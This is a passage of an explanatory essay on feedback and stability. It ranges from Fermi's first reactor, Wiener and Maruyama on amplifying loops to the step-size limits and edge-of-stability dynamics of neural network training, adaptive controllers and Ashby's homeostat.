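| Return opposes the change | 1, 0.5, 0.75 … settles at 0.67 | 1, −0.1, 1.11, −0.22, 1.24 … swings wider and wider |

In one kind of instability, a quantity runs away, moving steadily in one direction. The other is a growing oscillation, which passes through its target twice in every cycle, so a single reading taken near the target can look normal.

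Lags can make a correcting loop unstable, but in a self-amplifying loop they only slow the runaway. If the subtractor in Wiener's loop added the returned signal instead, the denominator 1 + λA would become 1 − λA. The limit on λ would then be 1 for one lag, three lags or a pure delay, because a very slow change passes through all of them at full strength. Above that limit, the signal in a loop with one lag of k seconds grows at a rate of (λ − 1)/k, so doubling the lag halves the rate.

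### How the growth ends

The microphone's howl stops growing at the amplifier's limit because of *saturation*, in which the gain falls as the signal gets larger. Growth can also stop because it uses up its supply. If the villagers had a g of 1.1, they would spend more than they received, which they could do only by drawing on savings. The boom would end when the savings ran out.

Growth usually continues for a while after the gain falls below 1. Suppose ten people in a town of 1,000 know a rumour, and everyone who hears it tells two people picked at random and then loses interest. At first almost every listener is new, so the gain is nearly 2. Once 500 people have heard the rumour, half the listeners already know it and the gain is 1. But many of those 500 have not told anyone yet, and the rumour reaches about 800 people before it dies out.

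Saturation and exhaustion also stop oscillations from growing. A ship's rudder can swing only as far as its stops, and its engine runs only while there is fuel. An oscillation that saturates usually becomes a steady swing, as in the organ pipe, whereas a runaway that saturates stays at one extreme. In either case, the equipment may break well before it reaches the limit.

### The reactor under the football stands

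Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks and uranium lumps, at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The loop gain of this chain reaction is called the *multiplication factor*, k. It is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, after subtracting those that escape or are absorbed by other atoms.

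A reactor with k below 1 is a self-amplifying loop that settles. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives the example of a source that supplies 100 neutrons per generation to a reactor with k = 0.6. The number of neutrons rises from 100 to 160, 196 and 218, and levels off at 250, which is 100/(1 − 0.6). With k = 0.986, the number levels off at 71.4 times the source.

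Fermi's group used this effect to find the threshold before they crossed it. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reported that the few neutrons uranium emits by itself were an adequate source. As the pile rose layer by layer, the group left a piece of indium foil near its centre each night and measured the foil's radioactivity in the morning. The count was 42 a minute at 15 layers, 221 at 29, 1,940 at 47 and 12,400 at 54. Because the count would grow without limit as the pile approached the threshold, it was hard to extrapolate, so they divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the count to get a ratio that would fall to zero instead. The ratio fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and its curve reached zero at about layer 56. They stopped building at layer 57. As a precaution during construction, they kept strips of cadmium, which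 absorbs neutrons, in the pile and took them out once a day to check the pile's progress.

With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and the intensity of the reaction doubled roughly every minute. On 2 December 1942 the group ran the pile for the first time. To hold the intensity at a chosen level, an operator pulled out the last strip, waited a few minutes for the meters to rise, and pushed the strip back to the point where k was 1. After that he only needed to move it a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. If the strip was one centimetre off, the intensity took about four hours to change substantially. Fermi wrote that this slowness made it "rather easy" to hold the level steady without automatic control.

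The group had automatic protection. Magnets held two safety rods out of the pile, and if the neutron intensity passed a set limit, the magnets released and weights pulled the rods in. This ended the first run at about half a watt, the figure given in Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project. Ten days later the group reached about 200 watts but went no higher because of the radiation outside the building.

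### Why people could keep up with it

The growth was slow because a small minority of neutrons are released late. Most neutrons leave a splitting atom almost instantly. The Department of Energy's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons Summary* (1993) puts the typical time from one generation of these prompt neutrons to the next at about 0.00005 seconds. But about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come later, from the decay of the fragments, and their generation time averages about 12.5 seconds. The average for both kinds together is about 0.08 seconds, some 1,600 times longer than for prompt neutrons alone. With this average and k = 1.0006, the reaction would double about every minute and a half. That is close to the minute Fermi observed, given that these figures are typical values and not measurements of his pile.

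The delayed neutrons have so much influence because the prompt ones cannot sustain the reaction by themselves. At k = 1.0006 the loop gain g of the prompt neutrons alone is about 0.994. One neutron therefore starts a rapid chain that totals about 170 neutrons, by the formula 1/(1 − g), and then dies out. The reaction as a whole grows only when delayed neutrons arrive and start new chains.

This protection disappears if k exceeds 1 by more than the delayed fraction, a condition engineers call *prompt critical*. A training page from the International Atomic Energy Agency gives an example without delayed neutrons, where k = 1.012 and the neutron lifetime is 60 microseconds. The power rises more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second. The same equation gives a rise by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ in one second, so heat or damage would have to stop it long before then.

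The table gives the growth at Fermi's k of 1.0006 over ten seconds, the time an operator might need to read the meter and move the strip. The middle row assumes a generation time twenty times the handbook's value, because neutrons live longer in graphite than in the water of most power reactors.

| Case | Doubling time | Growth in ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The pile as Fermi measured it | 1 minute | 12 per cent |
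| No delayed neutrons, generations of 0.001 seconds | 1.2 seconds | About 400 times |
| No delayed neutrons, generations of 0.00005 seconds | 0.06 seconds | About 10⁵² times |

The excess gain is the same in every row, but an operator could manage only the first case by hand.

A simple equation shows where the limit lies. The bather in the shower corrected at a rate k times an error he had felt T seconds earlier. (This k is a rate of correction, unrelated to the multiplication factor.) If the error also grows by itself at a rate a, then

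x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T).

The correction must outpace the growth, so k must be above a, but if k is too high, the delay makes the loop oscillate. With no growth, kT can be anywhere between 0 and 1.57. With aT = 0.5, kT must be between 0.5 and about 1.27, and with aT = 0.9, between 0.9 and about 1.05. Once aT reaches 1, no value of k works. A controller of this kind can therefore stabilise the quantity only if, without correction, the quantity would grow by a factor of less than e (about 2.7) during the delay. For Fermi's pile and a ten-second delay, aT is about 0.12, while in the other two rows it is 6 and 120. The reactor's equations differ in detail, since moving a rod changes the growth rate itself, but the comparison between growth and delay is similar. Stein's rule about available bandwidth and the growth of an instability compares the same two speeds.

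Power reactors have another safeguard. According to the Department of Energy, engineers generally design them so that a rise in temperature lowers k, which slows and eventually reverses an unwanted rise in power. This negative feedback has no effect until the reactor produces enough heat to warm itself, so a rise that starts from very low power continues unchecked until then, and safety depends on automatic shutdown and the operators. The margin provided by delayed neutrons can also shrink as a water-cooled reactor ages. The reactor burns uranium-235 and makes plutonium, which yields fewer delayed neutrons, so the delayed fraction can fall from 0.70 to 0.55 per cent. The same excess gain then makes power grow faster.

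### Wiener on markets

In the eighth chapter of *Cybernetics*, Wiener asked whether societies regulate themselves as bodies do, and was struck by how badly they do it. He attacked what he called an official article of faith in the United States, the belief that free competition is a homeostatic process in which selfish bargaining leads to stable prices and the common good.

Wiener drew his argument from the theory of games that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. He wrote that perfectly intelligent and ruthless players in a market must form coalitions. With many players, these coalitions generally don't settle into any one arrangement and usually end in betrayal. If the players tire of this and agree to live in peace, whoever breaks the agreement at the right moment gets the greatest reward. Wiener concluded that there is "no homeostasis whatever", citing booms and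 failures, dictatorships and revolutions, and wars that everyone loses.

Wiener admitted that real people are neither so clever nor so unprincipled. He thought small, close-knit communities had considerable homeostasis, because public opinion drives out a man who habitually cheats his neighbours. In a large society, wealth, privacy and libel law can protect him. Wiener considered control of the press, radio and other means of communication the most important factor working against homeostasis. These media could inform a large society about itself, but they belonged to wealthy people, depended on what sold, and attracted those who wanted power.

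Economists reply that prices do correct some imbalances. When bread is scarce, its price rises, so bakers make more and customers buy less. A glut has the opposite effect. This is negative feedback, and Wiener's game theory doesn't show that it fails. A game in which coalitions keep changing has no settled state to return to, but a shortage of one good can still shrink from week to week.

Booms and failures do not settle the question either, because a late correction also produces swings. Suppose farmers decide how many pigs to raise based on today's price, and the pigs take a year to reach the market. If the price of pork is 10 per cent too high, the farmers raise too many pigs, and next year the price is too low. If it is then 8 per cent too low, and 6.4 per cent too high the year after, the price is settling. If the errors are instead 12 and then 14.4 per cent, the swings are growing,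 although the feedback is negative in both cases. The same market may also contain speculators who buy because prices are rising, and that feedback is self-amplifying. The economists' reply therefore refutes Wiener's claim that there is no homeostasis at all, but it doesn't establish that markets are stable or that stable prices would serve the common good.

### The second cybernetics

In *The Second Cybernetics* (1963), Magoroh Maruyama argued that cybernetics had concentrated on thermostats and other systems that counteract deviations, and had paid too little attention to systems that amplify them. He proposed calling the study of amplifying systems "the second cybernetics". One of his examples is a small crack in a rock. Water collects in the crack, freezes and widens it, so it holds more water the next time. Eventually soil gathers and a tree grows in the crack, and its roots widen it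 further.

Another example is a city on a uniform plain. A farmer settles at an arbitrary spot and others join him. One opens a tool shop, which becomes a meeting place, and the village that grows around it attracts more farms. A historian looking for a feature of the land to explain the city's location would find none. Maruyama concluded that similar conditions can lead to dissimilar results even in a fully deterministic world, because the feedback loop amplifies differences too small for anyone to notice.

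He also gave a rule for finding the sign of a loop with many links. A link is negative if an increase in one thing causes a decrease in the next. A loop with an odd number of negative links counteracts deviations, and a loop with an even number amplifies them. In his model of a growing city, more people produce more rubbish, which breeds more bacteria and disease, which reduces the population. This loop has one negative link, so it counteracts growth. More people also bring modernisation and better sanitation, which reduces bacteria and disease and so lets the population grow. This loop has two negative links, so it amplifies growth. Whether the city as a whole amplifies or counteracts a deviation depends on the relative strength of all its loops.

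The complaint about neglect was a fair criticism of emphasis. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined positive feedback in 1943, and Wiener had analysed growing oscillations, but their main examples were machines and bodies that correct themselves. Maruyama acknowledged that economists had used the idea of amplification before cybernetics existed, but in *This Week's Citation Classic*, his look back at the paper, he complained that many economists were "still trapped in equilibristic or cyclistic theories".

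Maruyama drew particularly on the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who argued that in poor countries low living standards, bad health and inefficient work make one another worse. On this view, a government should push the economy strongly in the right direction for a while, after which the amplifying loops would take over and produce development out of all proportion to the investment. Maruyama recognised that such growth can level off, as when income tax takes a larger share of rising profits and eventually stabilises the amount of capital. But his rule gives only the sign of a loop, and whether development continues after the push ends depends on the gain, which is the fraction of each improvement that returns as further improvement. If half returns, the total improvement reaches twice the push's direct effect and development then stops. The economy can keep growing without more help only if each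 improvement leads to at least as much further improvement.

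## Training a neural network as a feedback loop

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", using arithmetic that depends on many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. To train the network, an engineer chooses a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. *Gradient descent* then calculates the *gradient*, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the calculation with the new values.

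This loop has the same parts as a thermostat. The parameters are the controlled system and the right answers are the reference. The loss supplies the error, the gradient turns the error into a correction, and the step size sets the gain. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, writes training in control engineers' notation as

w(n+1) = w(n) − u(n) + noise,

where w is the list of parameters and the control input u is the correction after scaling by the step size. The noise comes from estimating the gradient on a *batch*, a small random sample of the examples, instead of all of them.

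### The limit on the step size

The simplest case has one parameter x and the loss ½λx². Here λ is the *curvature*, which measures how steeply the sides of the bowl rise. (It is unrelated to the λ in Wiener's feedback formula.) The gradient is λx, so with step size η

x(n+1) = x(n) − ηλx(n) = (1 − ηλ)x(n).

This is the caretaker's equation with ηλ as the gain, so training is stable only while η is below 2/λ. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.2.

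| Step size η | Each step multiplies x by | x | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 … | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 … |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 … | 5, 1.25, 0.31, 0.08 … |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.38 … | 5, 11.3, 25.3, 57.0 … |

The first two runs have exactly the same losses, so the losses alone don't show that the parameter in the second run jumps from one side of the minimum to the other at every step.

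With many parameters, the bowl is steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in another. A step size of 0.09 multiplies the two errors by −0.8 and 0.91, so both shrink. A step size of 0.11 multiplies them by −1.2 and 0.89, and the steep direction diverges while the shallow one goes on improving. The largest curvature, or *sharpness*, therefore sets the limit for the whole network. (Mathematicians collect the curvatures in a table called the Hessian, and the sharpness is its largest eigenvalue.)

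The limit does not depend on where the minimum of the loss is. If the loss is ½λ(x − c)², each step multiplies the distance from c by 1 − ηλ, whatever the value of c. If someone has labelled all the wolves in a set of photographs as dogs, training can be stable and still produce a network that classifies wolves as dogs, just as the thermostat under the hot lamp holds its thermometer steady in a cold room. Stable training shows only that the loss is going down, not that it is the right loss.

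### From Wiener's filter to a learning rule

Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor and much of machine learning both minimize an average squared error, but they find the minimum in different ways.

Suppose one microphone in a cockpit picks up a pilot's voice mixed with engine noise, and a second one beside the engine picks up only the noise. An engineer wants to multiply the second signal, u, by some number w and subtract it from the first signal, d. Wiener's approach calculates the best w from the statistics of the signals. Setting the slope of the average squared error to zero gives

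w = (average of d × u)/(average of u²).

If the two averages are 3 and 4, w is 0.75. A practical filter uses many past values of u and needs many numbers like w, but the principle is the same. The engineer must know the averages beforehand.

In 1960 the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule that reaches the same answer by repeated correction. After each sample, the rule computes the error, e = d − wu, and adds μeu to w, where μ is the step size. This is gradient descent on ½e², one example at a time. The average correction is μ(3 − 4w). If w starts at zero and μ = 0.1, its average after each of the first three corrections is 0.3, 0.48 and 0.588, and it continues toward 0.75. The machine needs no statistics in advance, and if the engine changes, w adjusts to the change.

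The rule also has a step-size limit. The curvature is the average of u², which is 4, so the average of w settles only if μ is below 2/4, or 0.5. But a loud sample causes a much larger correction than a quiet one. If the samples are independent and follow a bell curve, the average squared distance from 0.75 stays bounded only if μ is below about 0.17, a third of the first limit. Sampling noise can therefore make a learning rule unstable at a step size that would be safe without it.

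### Momentum and stale gradients

Many optimisers, as engineers call the rules that update the parameters, add *momentum*. Each step then repeats a fraction β of the previous one:

x(n+1) = x(n) − ηλx(n) + β[x(n) − x(n−1)].

A common value of β is 0.9. In a shallow direction, where the gradient keeps pointing the same way, nine tenths of each push carries over to the next step, so by the sum in the previous section its total effect approaches ten times the original push. In a steep direction, momentum counteracts overshooting. At the edge of instability, x changes sign at every step, so the last movement was outward and momentum opposes the correction back to the centre. This raises the limit on η to 2(1 + β)/λ. For λ = 10 and β = 0.9, the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.38. The disadvantage is that oscillations shrink by only about 5 per cent a step.

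Yurii Nesterov's variant of momentum measures the gradient at the point to which momentum is about to carry the parameters. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues derived its step-size limit, (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)λ), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). In the same example this limit is about 0.14, lower than for gradient descent without momentum.

Delay also occurs when many computers share the work. If one is slow to compute a gradient, the others have already moved the parameters by the time it finishes, and engineers call that gradient *stale*. With gradients one step old, the step-size limit for λ = 10 falls from 0.2 to 0.1, by the same arithmetic that halved the caretaker's limit. A step size of 0.15, which halved the error every time in the table above, now makes the error swing wider and wider. Cohen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Niv Giladi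 and others in which networks trained this way performed worse on new data. Adjusting the step size to match the stability of well-tuned training without delays narrowed the gap.

### One controller and a whole class of losses

These limits all assume a bowl-shaped loss with constant curvature. Real losses have more complicated shapes that nobody can write down in full. Control engineers have methods for a similar problem, a valve whose response they know only roughly, and Laurent Lessard, Benjamin Recht and Andrew Packard applied those methods to optimisers.

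Their analysis divides the loop in two. One part is the optimiser's arithmetic, including its memory of earlier steps, which is linear and known exactly. The other part takes in the parameters and returns the gradient, and is known only through inequalities, for example that the curvature always lies between 1 and 25. A computer then searches for an energy-like quantity, calculated from the optimiser's state, that shrinks by a fixed factor at every step for every loss that satisfies the inequalities. Finding one proves that the optimiser converges on all these losses. If the search fails, the optimiser may still be stable. The size of the calculation does not depend on how many parameters the network has.

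One of their examples shows why this is useful. It uses momentum with η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, the best settings for quadratic losses with curvatures from 1 to 25. For any constant curvature in that range, the roots of the update equation have size 2/3 and errors die away quickly. But suppose the loss has its minimum at zero and a curvature of 25 everywhere except between x = 1 and x = 2, where it is 1. The optimiser can then enter a cycle through about 2.12, 0.65 and −1.80 and repeat it forever, because the parameter keeps moving between regions of different curvature, even though the optimiser would converge if either curvature applied everywhere.

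### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

In real networks, changing curvature can keep an apparently unstable loop under control. Cohen and colleagues found this by measuring the sharpness during a form of gradient descent that practitioners almost never use. They kept the step size fixed and calculated each gradient on all the training examples, which removed the sampling noise.

Their first network had two hidden layers of 200 units each and learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from the standard collection CIFAR-10. With η = 2/600, the limit on sharpness was 600. The sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training without reaching the limit. The researchers called this tendency to rise *progressive sharpening*.

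With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose past the limit of 200. As the simple theory predicts, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, a little further each time. The loss kept falling at first because the swings were still tiny, then spiked after about 215 steps. If the curvature had been constant, the swings would have grown forever. Instead, the loss came down again and kept falling over long periods, with many short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. The researchers named this regime the *edge of stability*.

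The same pattern appeared in eleven network designs, each with two kinds of loss, in a small language model, and in standard image networks trained on the whole of CIFAR-10. With momentum, the sharpness rose to the limit for momentum and stopped there. The most telling experiment cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped at 300. It could therefore still have risen before the cut, so the larger step size must have been holding it down.

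This pattern has exceptions. Sharpness rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, it typically drops near the end of training. Stanisław Jastrzębski and others had more or less conjectured the pattern in 2020, but they had experimented only with noisy batches, where the sharpness does not settle at any simple value.

An engineer could avoid the edge by choosing a very small step size, but training would take much longer. When the researchers trained an image network called VGG with steps small enough that their size had little effect, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps. That step size puts the limit at 12.5, so the two runs must pass through very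 different regions of the loss. Shrinking the step as the sharpness rose, by always setting η to one over the current sharpness, lowered the loss at every step but did much worse overall than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

### Why the swings do not grow forever

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained how training stays at the edge. A loss with two parameters shows the mechanism:

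L = ½sx² − as.

Here x is the position along the steepest direction, and s is the curvature in that direction, which training can also change. The term −as stands in for whatever makes a sharper network fit the data better, with a as the strength of that effect. Gradient descent gives

x(n+1) = (1 − ηs)x(n) and s(n+1) = s(n) + η(a − ½x(n)²).

While x is small, s rises steadily, which is called progressive sharpening. Once s passes 2/η, the swings in x grow. The direct effects of the left and right swings cancel, but x² is positive on both sides, so every swing lowers s. Once s falls below 2/η, the swings shrink and s starts to rise again. The table shows one such cycle with η = 0.1 and a = 2, where the threshold 2/η is 20.

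| Step | Size of the swing | Sharpness s | Part of the loss due to the swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 21.8 | 13 |
| 14 | 2.25 | 22.2 | 56 |
| 20 | 5.10 | 19.1 | 248 |
| 24 | 1.74 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 26 | 0.74 | 16.7 | 4.5 |

The loss rises a hundredfold and falls back within 26 steps. In the organ pipe, a growing vibration eventually lost energy as fast as it gained it. In the neural network, the growing oscillation moves the weights to a region where the loop gain ηs is lower.

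Damian and colleagues describe this as a negative feedback loop and show that a change of variables gives it the form of the predator-prey equations. Sharpness makes the swings grow, and larger swings then reduce the sharpness. The two effects balance when s equals 2/η and x² equals 2a, which is 4 in the example. In the two-parameter loss above, the second cycle is larger than the first. But in the three small networks that the researchers trained, two on photographs and one on sentences, the cycles soon approached the balance, and the theory closely predicted the loss and the sharpness throughout. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for another simple function, training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.

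The explanation by Damian and colleagues covers one unstable direction. In practice several directions reach the limit one after another, and their interactions can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoided this difficulty by ignoring the individual swings and following only the average path. If S is the sharpness and σ² the average squared size of the swing, the averaged parameters obey

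dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The swings therefore act as a penalty on sharpness. There is only one value of σ² that holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η, so the equation has no free setting to adjust. With several unstable directions a matrix replaces σ². The researchers call this averaged path a *central flow*, and along it the loss falls smoothly even while the measured loss jumps up and down. Their derivation is informal, but the flow stayed close to the real parameters over long runs on a variety of networks, which is strong evidence that the details of the swings matter little in the long run.

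Neither analysis explains why networks sharpen. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it would settle above its starting level and the step size leaves room for the increase. The paper also treats the optimiser as a filter and corrects the limit on sharpness using a root locus, a control engineer's plot of how a loop's behaviour changes with its gain.

### Adaptive optimisers and language models

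Most large networks train on batches, with an *adaptive* optimiser such as Adam. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides that parameter's step by the square root of the average, so a parameter with large gradients takes proportionally smaller steps. Cohen and other colleagues reported in 2022 that full-batch Adam also trains at an edge of stability, if one measures the sharpness after this rescaling. The central-flow analysis of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, shows that the optimiser's swings also steer the network towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

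The edge is harder to define when training uses batches, because the curvature differs from one batch to the next. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two batches have curvatures of 1 and 3 and the step size is 1. Each step multiplies the error by 0 or −2, with equal probability. Almost every run soon reaches 0 and stays there. But after ten steps, about one run in a thousand has an error 1,024 times its starting size, and the average squared error doubles with every step. The loop is therefore stable if judged by the typical run, but not if judged by the average squared error.

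Researchers therefore test for the edge directly. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 43 million to 787 million parameters and examined more than 3,000 saved copies from over 100 runs. For each copy, they replaced the loss with a *quadratic model*, a bowl-like surface with the same slope and curvature at that point, and ran the optimiser on it with larger and smaller step sizes. If the parameters diverged at a step size just above the one used in training, the network was at the edge.

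Negative curvature causes another kind of instability. In some directions, the loss slopes down on both sides like the top of a hill. If λ is −1, each step multiplies x by 1 + η, so x grows at any step size. Cai and colleagues found such directions throughout training, although after the early phase their curvature was less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature. In the quadratic model, x grows without limit along these directions, but the real loss does not keep sloping down in the same way, and training stays stable. The researchers therefore cancelled the negative curvature before testing for the edge of stability.

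They concluded that language models often, but not always, train at the edge of stability. The edge disappeared when the step size became small enough, as it usually does towards the end of a run, or when the batch was smaller than a threshold that varied with the training data. Runs could also go beyond the edge. At the largest step size shown, the quadratic model became unstable at about a tenth of that size. The real run still completed, but with a higher loss.

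Meterez and colleagues disagree about small batches. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences of text, then tested changes in both batch size and step size. They report an edge in every case. With large batches it is the familiar one, where the step is too long for the curvature. With small and medium batches, noise sets the limit, and an even smaller batch could make the quadratic model diverge. They argue that Cai and colleagues could not distinguish the two causes because they changed only the step size. But a loop at the edge because of noise should still diverge if the step size rises enough, and Cai and colleagues saw no divergence below their threshold at any step size they tried. Other differences between the experiments may explain this. Meterez and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each batch size, while Cai and colleagues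 scaled it by a rule, and the two groups removed the negative curvature by different methods. The case for an edge is good for large batches, where most of the evidence agrees.

The pattern changes in part with Muon, a newer optimiser that replaces the gradient of each matrix of parameters with a matrix whose main directions all have about the same strength. In a one-dimensional bowl, when ηλ reaches 2, a step at once leaves the loss unchanged, exactly reverses the step before, and puts the loop on the border of instability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters using Muon without its usual momentum. They found that a suitable measure of sharpness still levelled off at a limit and that training hovered around the point where a step neither raises nor lowers the loss, but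 successive steps came nowhere near reversing each other.

Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Kalra and others that reports edge-like behaviour in language models of up to 7 billion parameters. None of these experiments tested the largest commercial models, which are bigger.

### Loss spikes

People who train large models often see the loss jump suddenly and then recover, though sometimes it doesn't recover. Swings at the edge of stability are one cause. Damian and colleagues showed that a swing of size x adds roughly x²/η to the loss, where η is the learning rate, so the loss spikes when the swing is large and recovers once the sharpness has fallen.

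Meterez and colleagues describe a different cause, specific to adaptive optimisers. A language model has a set of parameters for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. If a rare token does not appear for a long time, the gradients for its parameters are zero and their running average shrinks towards zero. When the token appears again, the optimiser divides an ordinary gradient by a tiny number and takes a huge step. In control terms, the gain on that channel rises while the channel carries no signal. Rarely active units inside the network can have the same effect.

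The evidence that rare tokens cause spikes comes from tests in which the researchers froze the running averages. Nearly all of those tests diverged after a single very large spike until the researchers removed the most extreme 1 per cent of the text sequences. In normal training, Adam adds the new gradient to the running average before using that average to scale the step, which limits the damage. If the average keeps 95 per cent of its old value at each step, a common setting for language models, the step can be at most about 4.5 times its usual size. If it keeps 99.9 per cent, the step can be up to about 32 times its usual size. Rare tokens are therefore a plausible cause of some real spikes, but those spikes would be smaller than the ones in the frozen tests.

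A temporary rise in the loss can be worth accepting. Chen and colleagues increased the step size for partly trained models with 22 million and 130 million parameters. In some cases the loss rose at first, but by the end of the run the models had a lower loss on text they had not trained on.

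## Controllers that change their own rules

During training, a neural network is the controlled system. Other learning machines must control something else while they learn, such as an aircraft or a game of checkers, so two loops run at once. In the chapter on learning machines that he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener called these first-order and second-order programming. First-order programming applies the current rule to the current situation, while second-order programming uses a much longer record to revise that rule.

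In Wiener's aircraft predictor, the first level makes a forecast by weighting the plane's recent positions. The second level works out the weights from the long history of that flight and many similar ones. An engineer can calculate the weights on paper beforehand, but Wiener pointed out that the machine could also compile the statistics and set the weights itself.

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program on the same plan. For each legal move, it scores the resulting position on features such as the number of pieces on each side and their mobility, multiplies each score by a weight, and picks the move with the highest total. At intervals, the program stops playing and reviews its games, looking for the weights that best match the results, with a win counting as 1 and a loss as 0. It then plays with the new weights. If the weights never changed, a trick that beat the program once would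 beat it every time. By Wiener's account, the program could beat Samuel fairly consistently after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

Wiener thought he saw the same two levels in a fight between a mongoose and a cobra. The snake makes each strike separately. The mongoose feints and dodges, and its feints come earlier and earlier relative to the strikes, until it bites while the snake is stretched out and cannot move quickly. Wiener did not claim to be certain of this interpretation.

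### Why the simple stability test no longer works

Wiener wrote that a learning machine generally operates by non-linear feedback. Suppose a controller's correction is θe, where e is the error and θ is a fixed setting. Doubling the error doubles the correction, so the controller is linear. Now suppose a slower level sets θ to the average of e² over the past hour. If all the errors double, θ becomes four times as large and the correction eight times as large.

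How much such a machine amplifies a wave depends on the wave's size and on what came before it. No single arrow A describes the machine at a given frequency, so there is no fixed curve to compare with the point −1/λ. Wiener compared attempts to extend linear methods to such machines to the last days of Ptolemaic astronomy, when astronomers kept adding epicycles.

An engineer can still hold θ fixed and test the loop at each value θ might take. This is a good guide if θ changes slowly, but it can mislead if θ changes quickly, as with the momentum optimiser that cycled between two regions of different curvature. The test also doesn't show which values of θ the slower level will set.

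### Testing the ice

A driver on an icy road can test how slippery it is by giving the steering wheel a series of small, quick movements. These are too weak to cause a serious skid but strong enough for him to feel how the car responds, and he adjusts his steering to match. Wiener called this *informative feedback*. A machine can do the same by adding a weak, fast vibration to its normal input. A filter picks out the vibration in the output, where the vibration's size and timing show how the controlled system is responding. The machine then adjusts its corrections.

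Wiener attached two conditions. One is that the controlled system must change slowly compared with the normal input. Suppose a test movement of 0.1 turns the car by 0.05. The driver concludes that the car responds at half strength and doubles his corrections, which gives a loop gain of 1. If the car then reaches dry tarmac and responds at a strength of 1.2 before he tests again, the gain is 2.4, which is above the caretaker's limit of 2. Each correction then leaves an error 1.4 times as large as the last. A gun turret meets this condition more easily, because its grease does not stiffen noticeably within a few swings.

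The other condition is that the response to the fast test is a good guide to the response at ordinary speeds. Wiener thought this would often be true if only a few properties of the load could vary. The condition would fail for a car towing a trailer if quick movements of the wheel revealed the grip of the tyres but not the slow sway of the trailer.

Every test movement also disturbs the car a little. The Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum made this problem the basis of his theory of *dual control* in 1960. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) explains that his ideal controller has to probe the system to learn about it and also act cautiously to keep it stable. Doing too much of either interferes with the other, a conflict that machine-learning researchers know as exploration versus exploitation.

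### The homeostat

A machine can also change its rule without learning anything from its record. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described one such machine, the *homeostat*. It has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The further a magnet turns from its central position, the more current its unit sends to the other three units, which turns their magnets. Each connection has a sign and a strength. Depending on these settings, the magnets either return to the centre after a push or swing further and further away.

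When a magnet turns about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch in its unit moves to the next of 25 positions, which changes the settings of that unit's incoming connections. Ashby took the settings from a published table of random numbers. The four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The switches keep stepping, pausing two or three seconds for each trial, until the magnets return to the centre.

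In one demonstration with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed it again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. In another run he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The homeostat reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable when he removed it. He compared the homeostat with an autopilot that has its connections to the ailerons reversed. An ordinary autopilot connected this way would increase every roll until the plane crashed. A homeostat would start the same way, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one levelled the plane. He called such systems *ultrastable*.

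Ashby acknowledged that this method is useless if a wrong move brings sudden disaster, since the machine has to survive its failures to keep searching. The homeostat also usually loses its old adaptation when it finds a new one. He considered the search time the most serious difficulty. Suppose a random setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and finding a setting that is stable in one environment takes a second on average. Finding one that is stable in three environments then takes 100 seconds, and finding one that is stable in twenty takes 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 3.2 billion centuries. He thought that a homeostat with a hundred units instead of four would have practically no chance of success.

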